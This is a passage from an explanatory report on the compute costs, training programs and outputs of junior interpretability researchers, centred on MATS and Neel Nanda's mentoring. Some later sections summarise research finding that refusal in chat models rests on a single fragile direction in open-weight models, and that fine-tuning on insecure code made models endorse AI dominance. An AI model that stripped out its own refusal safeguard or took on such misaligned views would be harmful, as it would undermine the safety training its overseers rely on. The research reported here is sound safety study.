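Attribution patching avoids almost all of those passes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, developed it with Olah's team while working at Anthropic. The idea is to estimate what each patch would do from the slope of LD, without actually doing it. If *a* is a head's output, then

LD patched − LD corrupted ≈ (a clean − a corrupted) · ∂LD/∂a

where the last term is the gradient, the rate at which LD changes as *a* changes, measured on the corrupted prompt. Suppose for simplicity that the head's output is a single number, which is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean one, and that the gradient is 2. The formula predicts that LD will rise by 4, from −3.0 to 1.0, and gives a score of 0.67. In the invented example above, the true score was 0.75.

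One backward pass, the same procedure that developers use to train networks, computes the gradient for every activation at once. The whole method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Since a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, each pair of prompts needs about as much compute as four forward passes, however many components the researcher scores.

| Model | Patching every head | Attribution patching |
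|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, at 10¹³ operations a second | about 1 minute | about 1.5 seconds |
| 70-billion-parameter model, at 10¹⁴ operations a second | about 30 hours | about 1.5 minutes |

These figures are for 1,000 sentences of 15 tokens. The speed-up grows as the parts get smaller. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up for scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family.

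The method is less accurate, and Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which it overlooks important components. First, a head may already give almost all its attention to a single word. Changing its query slightly then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the query entirely might shift the attention elsewhere. Second, a component may push the answer up by one route and down by another. The two effects nearly cancel in the estimate, so a small error in either can make an important component look irrelevant. Their improved version recomputes the attention step exactly and blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which requires extra backward passes but catches many of the missed components.

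Nanda uses attribution patching to find candidates, then confirms them with activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that a simple version of the method beat all existing automated methods for finding circuits. The time a sweep takes is therefore no longer much of a barrier, even for large models, but the researcher still needs access to a machine with enough memory to hold the model.

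### How a sparse autoencoder works

Patching shows which head matters but gives little information about what the head carries. In a second type of project, a researcher tries to read that information with a sparse autoencoder. If the model holds its features in superposition, the autoencoder's larger dictionary might separate them.

The autoencoder takes the list of activations **x** at one point in the model. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,304 numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list **f**, with between 16,000 and a million entries in the versions that Google released, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original:

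**f** = σ(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec

The function σ sets small entries to zero. In the version Google used, each entry has its own threshold, learned during training, which serves the same purpose as the threshold in the five-feature example of superposition. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activations. A researcher works out what that direction might mean by reading texts on which the matching entry of **f** is active.

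Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in **f**)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the weight of the second. If λ is 0.1, a reconstruction with an error of 4 that uses 30 features has a loss of 7. One with an error of 3 that uses 50 features has a loss of 8, so training favours the first reconstruction. There is no correct value of λ, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope* that researchers don't agree on how to measure an autoencoder's quality. Developers therefore train several autoencoders with different settings and compare them.

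### Training one and borrowing one

Using an already trained autoencoder takes about as little compute as the sweep on GPT-2 small. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates released autoencoders on up to 150,000 activations. Running Gemma 2 2B on enough text to produce that many activations takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or under a minute and a half on an ordinary GPU, and the autoencoder adds very little compute.

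Training an autoencoder takes more compute than using an existing one. Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 release, on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. One of medium width took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's specialised chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about a day, not counting the time needed to run Gemma and produce the activations. The widest autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B have about 4.8 billion weights each, nearly twice as many as the model itself, and each covers only one point in one layer.

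A well-funded student could still manage a day on eight chips, but the full release took far more compute because it included more than 2,000 autoencoders. A circuit can run through any layer, so the team covered every layer of two models, at three points in each layer, and part of a third model, with a range of widths and values of λ. The work took over 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk because regenerating them would have cost much more. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the total at about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the release took more than 6 × 10²², or about 20 years on one data-centre GPU at the speed assumed above. The full sweep of GPT-2 small takes about a hundred-millionth of that compute.

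Gemma Scope 2, the successor released in December 2025, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) says it stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. Part of the growth comes from tools that span several layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the number of weights in these tools grows with the square of the number of layers, because a feature found in one layer can contribute to the reconstruction of every later one. Even with more efficient code, these tools needed much more compute to train than single-layer ones, so the team started them from trained single-layer versions to save time.

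People outside the large laboratories train their own sparse autoencoders on a smaller scale. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training took about 24 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, for an autoencoder on a language model, and half an hour on a consumer card for a toy model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used 50 million tokens to train some of its autoencoders, while Google used at least 80 times as many. The smaller amount may be enough to compare two training methods, but it is much less clear whether it can support claims about what Gemma represents.

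At the other extreme, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) required training a transcoder for every layer of a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what a block of neurons computes instead of copying its own input. The project used 32 H200s, which are among the more expensive data-centre GPUs.

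### What the shared tools supply

A newcomer in 2026 does very little of this from scratch. TransformerLens, a library that Nanda created, loads an open model and lets the user access each activation by name, so a patching experiment takes a few lines of code. SAELens does a similar job for sparse autoencoders. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* recommends the website Neuronpedia for exploring Gemma Scope's features without writing any code. The smallest Gemma 2 model fits on a GPU that is free to use, according to The Next Web (2024).

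Two other projects address the shortage of suitable models and of machines to run them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained the Pythia models for research and published them in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with snapshots from throughout training. nnsight, a library from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, can send an experiment to a remote service that keeps large open models loaded, so a student with a laptop can patch a model too large for any machine she could afford. The US National Science Foundation funds the service, so students can use it for free.

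Google paid to train the Gemma Scope autoencoders because, according to Lieberum and colleagues, the high cost of training a full set was limiting research outside industry. The release is very useful to junior researchers, but it covers only the models Google chose. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported no known public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or the smallest Pythia model. A researcher who wanted to use transcoders on one of these models had to train them, as the project with 32 H200s did, or pick another model.

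Borrowing also means accepting someone else's decisions, which may be undocumented. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's open models, discarded unusually large activations before training but didn't specify the cut-off, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had to try three values when evaluating the autoencoders. A beginner who didn't know about the filtering could feed in every activation and mistake the resulting errors for a discovery about the model.

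### What one person's project would cost

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of its compute, so it is a useful guide to what a more ambitious project needs. One transcoder for one layer took about three hours on an H200, but the training runs and sweeps over settings for a single layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours. Five sets covering every layer took another 140 hours, and sweeps for another design took between 225 and 350. With the evaluations, the listed items total roughly 900 to 1,000 H200-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $3,000, plus the cost of 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude, which judged the results.

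For a training program, $3,000 a person is a noticeable but manageable expense. A cohort of 40 doing projects of this size would need about $120,000 for GPUs. If all 40 did patching experiments on GPT-2 small instead, they could probably share a handful of consumer cards, and the cost would be close to nothing.

Patching and attribution patching on small open models need little compute, and so do toy models of superposition. These projects don't depend on continued help from laboratories, because the weights are already public and the computation fits on hardware that students own. The same is true of training one small autoencoder, as long as one is enough to answer the question.

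Projects that use Gemma Scope or a remote service need little compute from the researcher because someone else has supplied most of it. Another researcher can repeat a Gemma Scope analysis in an afternoon, but checking whether the result depends on how Google trained the autoencoders could require training new ones. For a circuit that spans many layers, that could mean training dozens, which would exceed a student's budget.

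## How many junior researchers did programs take in, and what limited the number?

MATS accepted about 15 per cent of its applicants in the winter of 2023–24, and its reasons for turning the rest away had little to do with compute. A whole cohort can run patching experiments on a handful of graphics cards, so interpretability could take in almost everyone who applied if compute were the only limit.

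### Intake in 2025 and 2026

In summer 2025 MATS supported 98 fellows with 57 mentors. Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, calls it the largest AI safety research fellowship and says it usually takes 100 fellows twice a year. For 2026 he planned summer and winter cohorts of 120 fellows each and an additional cohort in the autumn.

These totals cover every subject MATS supports, including policy and biosecurity, so the number working on interpretability is much smaller. They also include some fellows who aren't junior researchers. Nanda, who supervises one of the interpretability groups, has taken people who had already written several papers in the field.

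ARENA is a taught course, so it probably needs less individual supervision than a fellowship. Open Philanthropy recommended a $223,569 grant for it, paid to the company Conjecture. SPAR, LASR Labs, Apart Research and the Anthropic Fellows Program also bring people into AI safety research, so MATS accounts for only part of the field's intake.

### The winter of 2023–24

MATS's fifth cohort drew 429 applicants for 63 places, as Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. MATS chooses its mentors first and then lets them pick their own participants, then called scholars. Applicants therefore competed to work with particular mentors, whose acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent. There were more good applicants than places. Rocket and colleagues, who worked for MATS, thought that even the people who narrowly missed out were generally quite talented.

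Money was short, however, so before the program began, MATS and its partner AI Safety Support cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which MATS estimated would make room for about 18 more scholars. They had first asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 that scholars went on to receive, and 35 per cent said they would have attended without a stipend. Alumni are a biased sample, because they already know what the program did for them and because anyone who found the old stipend too low would not have attended. MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher.

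Judging by the estimate of 18, MATS was probably shorter of stipend money than of housing or office space. Over ten weeks of 40 hours, the cut saved $4,000 per scholar, or about $252,000 in all. MATS put the full cost of a place at roughly $35,000, so the saving would have paid for only about seven more people. The estimate fits much better if only stipend money was short. A fund that could pay 63 people $12,000 each could have paid only 47 people $16,000 each, a difference of 16. AI Safety Support did pay the stipends separately from MATS's other costs, and Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $732,631 to it for that winter's program, enough for 61 stipends of $12,000.

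### What one place costs

Kidd quoted the same $35,000 when he asked donors to pay for extra scholars in the summer 2025 program, for which MATS advertised a $12,000 stipend. The $35,000 excludes MATS staff time and probably the value of the work mentors could have done instead. The table adds rough estimates of both and assumes that the $35,000 includes the stipend.

| Item | Cost per person, ten-week program |
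|---|---|
| Stipend | $12,000 |
| Housing, office, food, travel, compute and events | about $23,000 |
| Program staff | about $7,000 |
| Mentor's time | $14,000 to $21,000 |
| Total | $56,000 to $63,000 |

The staff cost estimate assumes eight employees, each paid $100,000 a year, and two 60-person cohorts a year. MATS had eight full-time staff when its cohorts were that size, but the salary is a guess.

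In the winter survey, scholars reported that their mentors spent a median of 2 hours a week communicating with them and an average of 3, or between 20 and 30 hours over the program. To estimate the value of an hour of mentors' time, Rocket and colleagues used mentors' answers to two questions about research managers, the MATS staff who check on each scholar's progress every week. Mentors said how large a grant they would accept in place of the research manager and how many productive hours the manager had saved them. Among mentors who had gained any time, the answers implied an average value of $690 an hour, which is probably too high because research managers were also useful in other ways. Even at half that rate, a mentor's time costs at least as much per scholar as the program's staff.

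Grant records give a rough check on the other items, which add up to about $42,000. Besides the stipend grant, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* lists $2,641,368 for the program. Together, the two grants come to about $54,000 for each of the 63 scholars. The true cost could be somewhat lower or higher, because the larger grant was not tied to a single cohort and other donors also contributed.

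Costs have risen since then. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend for the cohort starting in January 2027 is $19,200 for twelve weeks, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. A fellow who worked only on GPT-2 small would spend almost none of the compute budget, but MATS would still have to house, pay and supervise them.

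### Whether money or mentor time ran out first

MATS called mentor time its limiting constraint. When Rocket and colleagues asked the winter mentors what they would give up to take on another scholar, 95 per cent said time for their own projects, and 20 per cent also said time with the scholars they already had.

According to the same retrospective, MATS was short of funds and could not admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. Each mentor had named a maximum. Most received fewer scholars than that, some received exactly that number, and two received more. The 95 per cent figure therefore measures the burden an extra scholar would have placed on a mentor, which most mentors were willing to accept. In the formula for a program's intake, the money limit *B/c* was lower than the supervision limit *H/h* for most of MATS's mentors that winter, and higher for a few. MATS was also short of money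 for choosing and training people. It could afford coding tests for only 20 to 32 per cent of each mentor's applicants, and 15 people went through Nanda's training phase without a stipend.

Money soon became less of a problem. In the discussion under the retrospective, a MATS organiser wrote that funding was not the bottleneck for the summer 2024 program. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.7 million for the summer 2023 cohort, with $1,240,840 going to AI Safety Support and $428,942 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In 2024 it recommended about $5.8 million for the two cohorts after that winter. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists $2,381,609 of this, and the other $3,382,029 was for MATS itself. Kidd has since described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving, though he was still raising money to expand.

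MATS grew mostly by recruiting more mentors. An earlier cohort had four scholars for each mentor (60 scholars and 15 mentors), and by summer 2025 there were fewer than two fellows for each mentor. Mentors sometimes share a group, so these ratios only roughly indicate how much supervision anyone received, but there is no sign that MATS grew by assigning more people to each mentor.

MATS also received applications from 115 prospective mentors that summer, about twice as many as took part, so willing mentors were fairly plentiful. The figures don't show how many of the others MATS would have wanted with more money. When it chooses mentors, it considers how much their research might reduce the risk from AI, how experienced they are and what they would otherwise do with the time. It also tries not to tilt the whole field towards one kind of research. After the winter program, it planned to reduce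 the share of mechanistic interpretability for this reason.

Programs can also take in more people by reducing *h*, the mentor time each person needs. Research managers reduce it somewhat by helping scholars set goals, settle disputes and write reports. Mentors estimated that the managers had given them about 130 extra productive hours in total that winter. If the mentors had spent all those hours on supervision, they could have taken on four to six more scholars, less than a tenth of the cohort.

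Nanda considered the same problem when someone proposed giving 20 early-career interpretability researchers one-year grants of about $100,000 each, with light mentoring such as a monthly call. He liked the idea but said that money was not what held it back. Somebody would have had to run it, and he wasn't sure that the recipients would do good work without mentorship, though he thought a monthly call might be enough. His comment concerned only this proposal, and MATS's winter shortage is evidence that interpretability did not always have enough money.

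Small grants are easier to arrange when the person giving them already knows the field. Manifund, a platform that lets selected people give away donors' money, lists several grants by Nanda, including $5,400 and $15,000 for interpretability research in 2026. A grant of that size can support one researcher for a few months, but somebody still has to judge the applicant and the project.

### How Nanda chooses people

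Nanda asked applicants for the winter cohort to spend about ten hours, and at most sixteen, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and to show him what they found. He accepted 30 into a month of online training. They watched him do research, discussed papers and programmed in pairs, and then spent two weeks on a research sprint with a partner. Ten went on to work with him in Berkeley, and he chose them mainly for how they did in the sprint. The pairs he accepted continued the projects they had started.

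His process for the cohort that began in January 2026 was much the same. Applicants had about twelve hours for the task, roughly 32 people entered the online phase, and about eight advanced. He says he wants the most promising people rather than those with the best credentials. In one earlier cohort, five of the eight had little experience with mechanistic interpretability.

This method lets Nanda see people do something close to the actual job, but the people he rejects also have to do a lot of work. Some of them still benefit. In one cohort, five people who didn't get past his online phase met other MATS mentors through it and joined their groups.

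It also makes good use of his time. He can lecture to 30 people as easily as to ten, and in the research phase he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so eight people take six hours. At the two hours per person that the median winter scholar reported, six hours would cover only three people. This comparison may somewhat overstate the time he saves, because the two hours may include written messages and his six don't. His time is still limited, and he warns applicants that he is one person working with more than 30 participants in the online phase.

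Written applications seem to be a poor guide to how well people will do. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, compared what applicants submitted with the ratings mentors later gave them. Its figures are provisional because MATS has not published them under its name, but its count of about 120 offers for summer 2026 matches Kidd's plan for the cohort. It also reports about 2,200 applicants, which would make the acceptance rate about 5 per cent.

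A coding test predicted who got into MATS but barely correlated with the later ratings. All the information in the applications explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. These results cover only admitted applicants, so they may understate how well the tests separate strong from weak applicants in the full pool. They still support Nanda's decision to give people a trial, but the comparison of research groups did not include him, and the analysis can't show whether his sprint predicts any better.

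Mentors' average ratings of MATS participants stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, starting in summer 2024. This is some evidence that quality did not fall as MATS expanded, but mentors probably rate people against what they have come to expect, so they could easily miss a gradual decline.

### What happens after the program

Ten weeks is rarely long enough to finish a paper, and most scholars want to continue, so MATS offers an extension. An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* said scholars had to find their own funding for it. From the winter cohort, 42 people applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and 30 received grants. Five others already had funding.

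That is a high success rate for a fund that had recently become harder to get money from. Bergal (2023) explained in *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants, that the fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Applications had grown from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. MATS scholars had some advantages over other applicants. One of the fund's grantmakers held a workshop for them, and MATS had modelled a compulsory research plan on the fund's application form. MATS treated outside funding as independent evidence of a project's quality when it decided whom to accept into the extension.

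MATS now arranges funding for extensions itself and accepts about 80 per cent of the fellows who apply for one. According to MATS, roughly 75 per cent of all fellows continue, for six to twelve months. This saves fellows a round of grant applications, but it also means MATS spends much more on most of them than the cost of a twelve-week place. If the stipend stayed at the current $1,600 a week, six more months would add about $41,600 per fellow, not counting housing or compute.

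In 2024, about five months after the winter cohort's extension ended, MATS had answers from 18 of the 36 participants. Eleven were working full time on AI safety and four more did some safety-related work. A third of the respondents were independent researchers, and 22 per cent were doing doctorates. Three had no job or funding, which MATS called a partial failure on its part. With so few respondents, sampling error alone means the underlying unemployment rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 41 per cent.

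During the winter program, mentors judged that 23 of the 56 scholars they assessed could get an offer from a safety team at an AI laboratory within a year. In the follow-up, MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a leading laboratory and done so, although several had tried. One person had joined a laboratory in a technical role outside safety. The mentors were assessing what scholars could achieve, and some may have found such jobs later, but many who were good enough to train seem to have had no job available to them.

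When the main program ended, more than 60 per cent of winter scholars also named a thin publication record as an obstacle to their careers. The extension helped, since about 75 per cent of its participants released their work in some form, from conference papers to blog posts and code. MATS describes the share with a peer-reviewed paper in two ways, which work out to different figures, 43 and 57 per cent.

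MATS says that about 80 per cent of its alumni across all cohorts work on AI safety or security. Some of them would have done so anyway. When asked what they would have been doing that winter without MATS, 24 per cent of scholars said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent said independent alignment research with a mentor.

*Where do MATS alumni go?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, draws on a survey that 123 alumni chose to answer in 2025. Its employment figures are hard to trust because they place all four respondents from the 2024 extension at leading laboratories, which is difficult to reconcile with what MATS found a few months earlier. The answers about how MATS had helped are more informative. Alumni most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference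 (21). Better skills can add to what the field produces, but a stronger CV or a good reference mostly helps its owner compete for jobs, and while there are few jobs, much of that benefit comes at another applicant's expense.

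## What did junior researchers in interpretability produce?

Junior researchers, with support from REMIX, MATS and small grants, wrote several of the interpretability papers that the field now uses or argues about. Some papers introduced methods, such as an automated search for circuits, and others made claims about models, for instance about why a chat model refuses a request. Later researchers corrected or qualified most of this work, as usually happens with widely used research. The junior researchers' share of the credit is harder to judge, because most had experienced supervisors and several had published before.

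### Methods that other researchers took up

Kevin Wang's team traced the Mary and John circuit through a long series of patching experiments that they chose and ran by hand. Arthur Conmy belonged to that team, and a few months later he and four others automated much of the search. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a model as a graph in which connections carry the output of one component to the next. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with every connection in place and works backwards from the output. It overwrites what passes along one connection with the value from a corrupted prompt, then measures how far the model's predictions have shifted using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

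D(p ‖ q) = Σₜ p(t) log (p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability that the cut-down model gives it. If cutting a connection raises D by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes it. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. Cutting one connection might change these to 0.7 and 0.3, for a D of about 0.03. Cutting another might change them to 0.5 each, for a D of about 0.19. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC would remove the first connection and keep the second.

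The main test used a behaviour that other researchers had already explained by hand. GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which the earlier researchers had found. Testing every connection on 1,000 short sentences would take an ordinary GPU a little over three hours, by the same rough estimate as for the sweep of heads.

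ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. It tended to miss heads that push against the right answer, and its results depended heavily on how the researcher corrupted the prompt and scored the output. Conmy and colleagues also warned that the hand-made circuits they compared its results with probably contained mistakes, so agreement with them is limited evidence that a circuit is right. A paper that Conmy co-wrote soon showed that attribution patching outperformed ACDC. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, still uses ACDC as its example of automated circuit discovery.

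Sparse autoencoders had a much larger influence. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had proposed using them to separate features in superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried this on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). One training run took less than an hour on a single data-centre GPU.

To judge whether the features meant anything, they had GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was active and describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, the features did far better than individual neurons or standard statistical methods in the early layers,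 but hardly better in the last one. The dictionaries also lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly like going from 25 equally likely options for the next token to 40.

Anthropic and Google later trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, but doubts about the method also grew, including among researchers who had helped develop it. Nanda's publications on ML Anthology include two 2025 papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Cunningham and colleagues had already seen a hint of the first paper's conclusion when no setting of the sparsity penalty stood out as the right one. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up a model's activations. Nanda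 now tells applicants that autoencoders are useful but that it is easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do. Others are still trying to repair the method, for instance in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

By 2025 the most capable models wrote pages of reasoning before answering, and patching one token at a time was poorly suited to studying it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which sentences in the reasoning determine the answer. They cut the text just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They kept the continuations in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning, then measured the KL divergence between the final answers in those continuations and the answers the model gave when the original sentence stayed in.

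In one problem, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit takes four binary digits except the leading 6, which is written 110 rather than 0110. The model was on course to answer 20 until its thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first, after which its chance of getting the right answer rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, misses the importance of this sentence because the model has not yet done the conversion. Across 20 stretches of reasoning on ten maths problems, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt mattered more than those in which it did the arithmetic.

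This experiment needs far more compute than a sweep of GPT-2 small. The model, a version of DeepSeek R1 with 14 billion weights, is slightly too big for a 24-gigabyte consumer card. Its reasoning averaged 144 sentences, so resampling at every sentence would require about 288,000 continuations and take at least two days on a data-centre GPU.

Resampling needs no access to a model's internals, but Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model and found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.22) with its measured importance. They called the work preliminary and noted that a sentence's position in the text confounds the attention measure. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which looks for ways to stop people from training copies of a model on its published reasoning, nevertheless uses the attention measure to pick out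 important sentences, an example of how a junior team's caveats can easily be overlooked when others adopt its method.

### Findings that later work revised

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and five colleagues studied what this training changes inside a model. Using a benchmark of 100 harmful instructions, they report that a single direction in the activations was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in each chat model they examined. The result suggests that safety training can leave a model with a simple and fragile safeguard, which matters most when anyone can download the weights. Nanda, who supervised the work, says it inspired projects at several leading laboratories, including a paper from Meta on fixing the weakness.

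Later researchers found that refusal is more complicated, and *Minionese* (2026) summarises two of their corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the refusal direction from one that represents whether a request is harmful, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and refusals because the model lacks the ability. Each category had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to explain why, and found a core of features common to all the categories plus others that affect the style of a particular refusal. The 2024 claim therefore describes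 the model's behavior fairly well, but its internals less well.

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned (trained further) only on insecure computer code endorsed extremist politics and AI dominance when asked about unrelated subjects. Experts surveyed beforehand had not expected this effect, known as emergent misalignment. It was awkward to study because it needed a model with 32 billion weights whose answers were coherent only 67 per cent of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues therefore produced the effect in models that were easier to work with. They report 99 per cent coherence, and their smallest models have half a billion weights and fit easily on an ordinary GPU.

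They could also produce the flaw with a very small change to one weight matrix. Normally, fine-tuning a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns can alter 25 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter has only two lists of 5,000 numbers, **a** and **b**, and changes the matrix's output for an input **x** by

(**a** · **x**) **b**

The adapter can only add more or less of one fixed direction, **b**, so a researcher has one number to examine per token. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used such adapters on nine layers of a 14-billion-weight model to study what it had learned from fine-tuning. Their follow-up at a leading conference, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that a model can learn to limit its misbehaviour to the subject of its fine-tuning, but that general misbehaviour is the more stable and efficient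 solution, which would explain why training tends to produce it.

Critics doubt that emergent misalignment is as broad as its name implies. One commenter on the forum version of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argued that it spread across topics but appeared only in response to requests for open-ended advice. The researchers replied that this was a question of definitions. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* criticises how researchers measure it, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of prompts on other subjects, a high rate for models meant to be safe but still a minority of answers.

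*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is the most sceptical. Its experiments reproduced emergent misalignment but showed that it was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the improvement came from a difference in the length of the answers. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. They found only limited evidence of the stable internal signature that the work on convergent representations was meant to establish. Independent teams have now produced emergent misalignment several times, so the effect looks real, but its internal explanation is still unsettled.

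### How junior the authors were

Most of this work came out of programs, and all of it had help from more experienced people.

| Work | Program or grant | Models studied | Experienced help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | REMIX | GPT-2 small and smaller models | advice from Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt |
| Cunningham and colleagues | MATS, Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy | Pythia-70M and 410M | Sharkey |
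| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | MATS | open chat models | Nanda |
| Turner and colleagues | MATS | models from half a billion weights up | Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan |
| Bogdan and colleagues | MATS | DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B | Nanda, Conmy |

REMIX did produce a widely used method, although Shlegeris and Greenblatt did not single it out when they looked back on the program. Conmy called himself an independent researcher in the paper, but he had already co-written the Mary and John study. Two of his co-authors were at University College London and one was at Cambridge. They were all early in their careers in AI safety, but they had more experience than the REMIX applicants who knew some Python and linear algebra and had never seen a transformer.

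The refusal team also had a mix of research experience. Wes Gurnee was first author of an interpretability paper with Nanda in 2023, and Nina Panickssery had already been through MATS with a different mentor. Anna Soligo, who worked on emergent misalignment, wrote a 2025 conference paper without Nanda on interpretability in a different kind of AI system, according to ML Anthology's *Soligo, Anna*. Nanda has said that some of those who helped explain emergent misalignment came to him with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. The same person could easily fit both descriptions, because someone new to mechanistic interpretability can still know how to do research.

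Nanda has described the backgrounds of 33 people from four recent cohorts. Seven were undergraduates and five were former software engineers. Nine were doing or had recently finished doctorates in machine learning, and one was a postdoctoral researcher in the field. So nearly a third had research training in machine learning before they met him, although the undergraduates show that he does not require it.

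Bogdan and colleagues are unusually clear about who did what. The two first authors, Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar, did research, engineering and writing, and Nanda was the main supervisor. The juniors did most of the work, but Conmy proposed the resampling method, which was the paper's central idea and its most original part. Nanda thinks this is roughly how supervision should help. He argues that people take a long time to learn how to choose a good problem, abandon a dead end and design a conclusive experiment, but that someone experienced can help a project with these things in very little time.

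The same paper shows how a successful trainee can later provide the mentoring that programs need to take on new people. Within about two years, Conmy had gone from REMIX-funded researcher to joint senior author, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind under Nanda.

### Nanda's count

In an August 2025 advertisement for applicants, Nanda wrote that over the previous three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 top conference papers. Wiblin repeated the figure of 50 researchers when introducing an interview with Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and quoted him as calling his success "mostly luck". MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a more recent profile, gives the number of researchers he has mentored as about 60.

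Public records make the figure of 15 conference papers by mid-2025 plausible. ML Anthology lists 46 publications with Nanda as an author, including 19 papers at the three main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) from 2023 to 2025 and five more from 2026. Many of the other publications are workshop papers, some of them early versions of main conference papers also on the list. The list doesn't record which papers came from MATS, and Nanda was first author of one of the 19.

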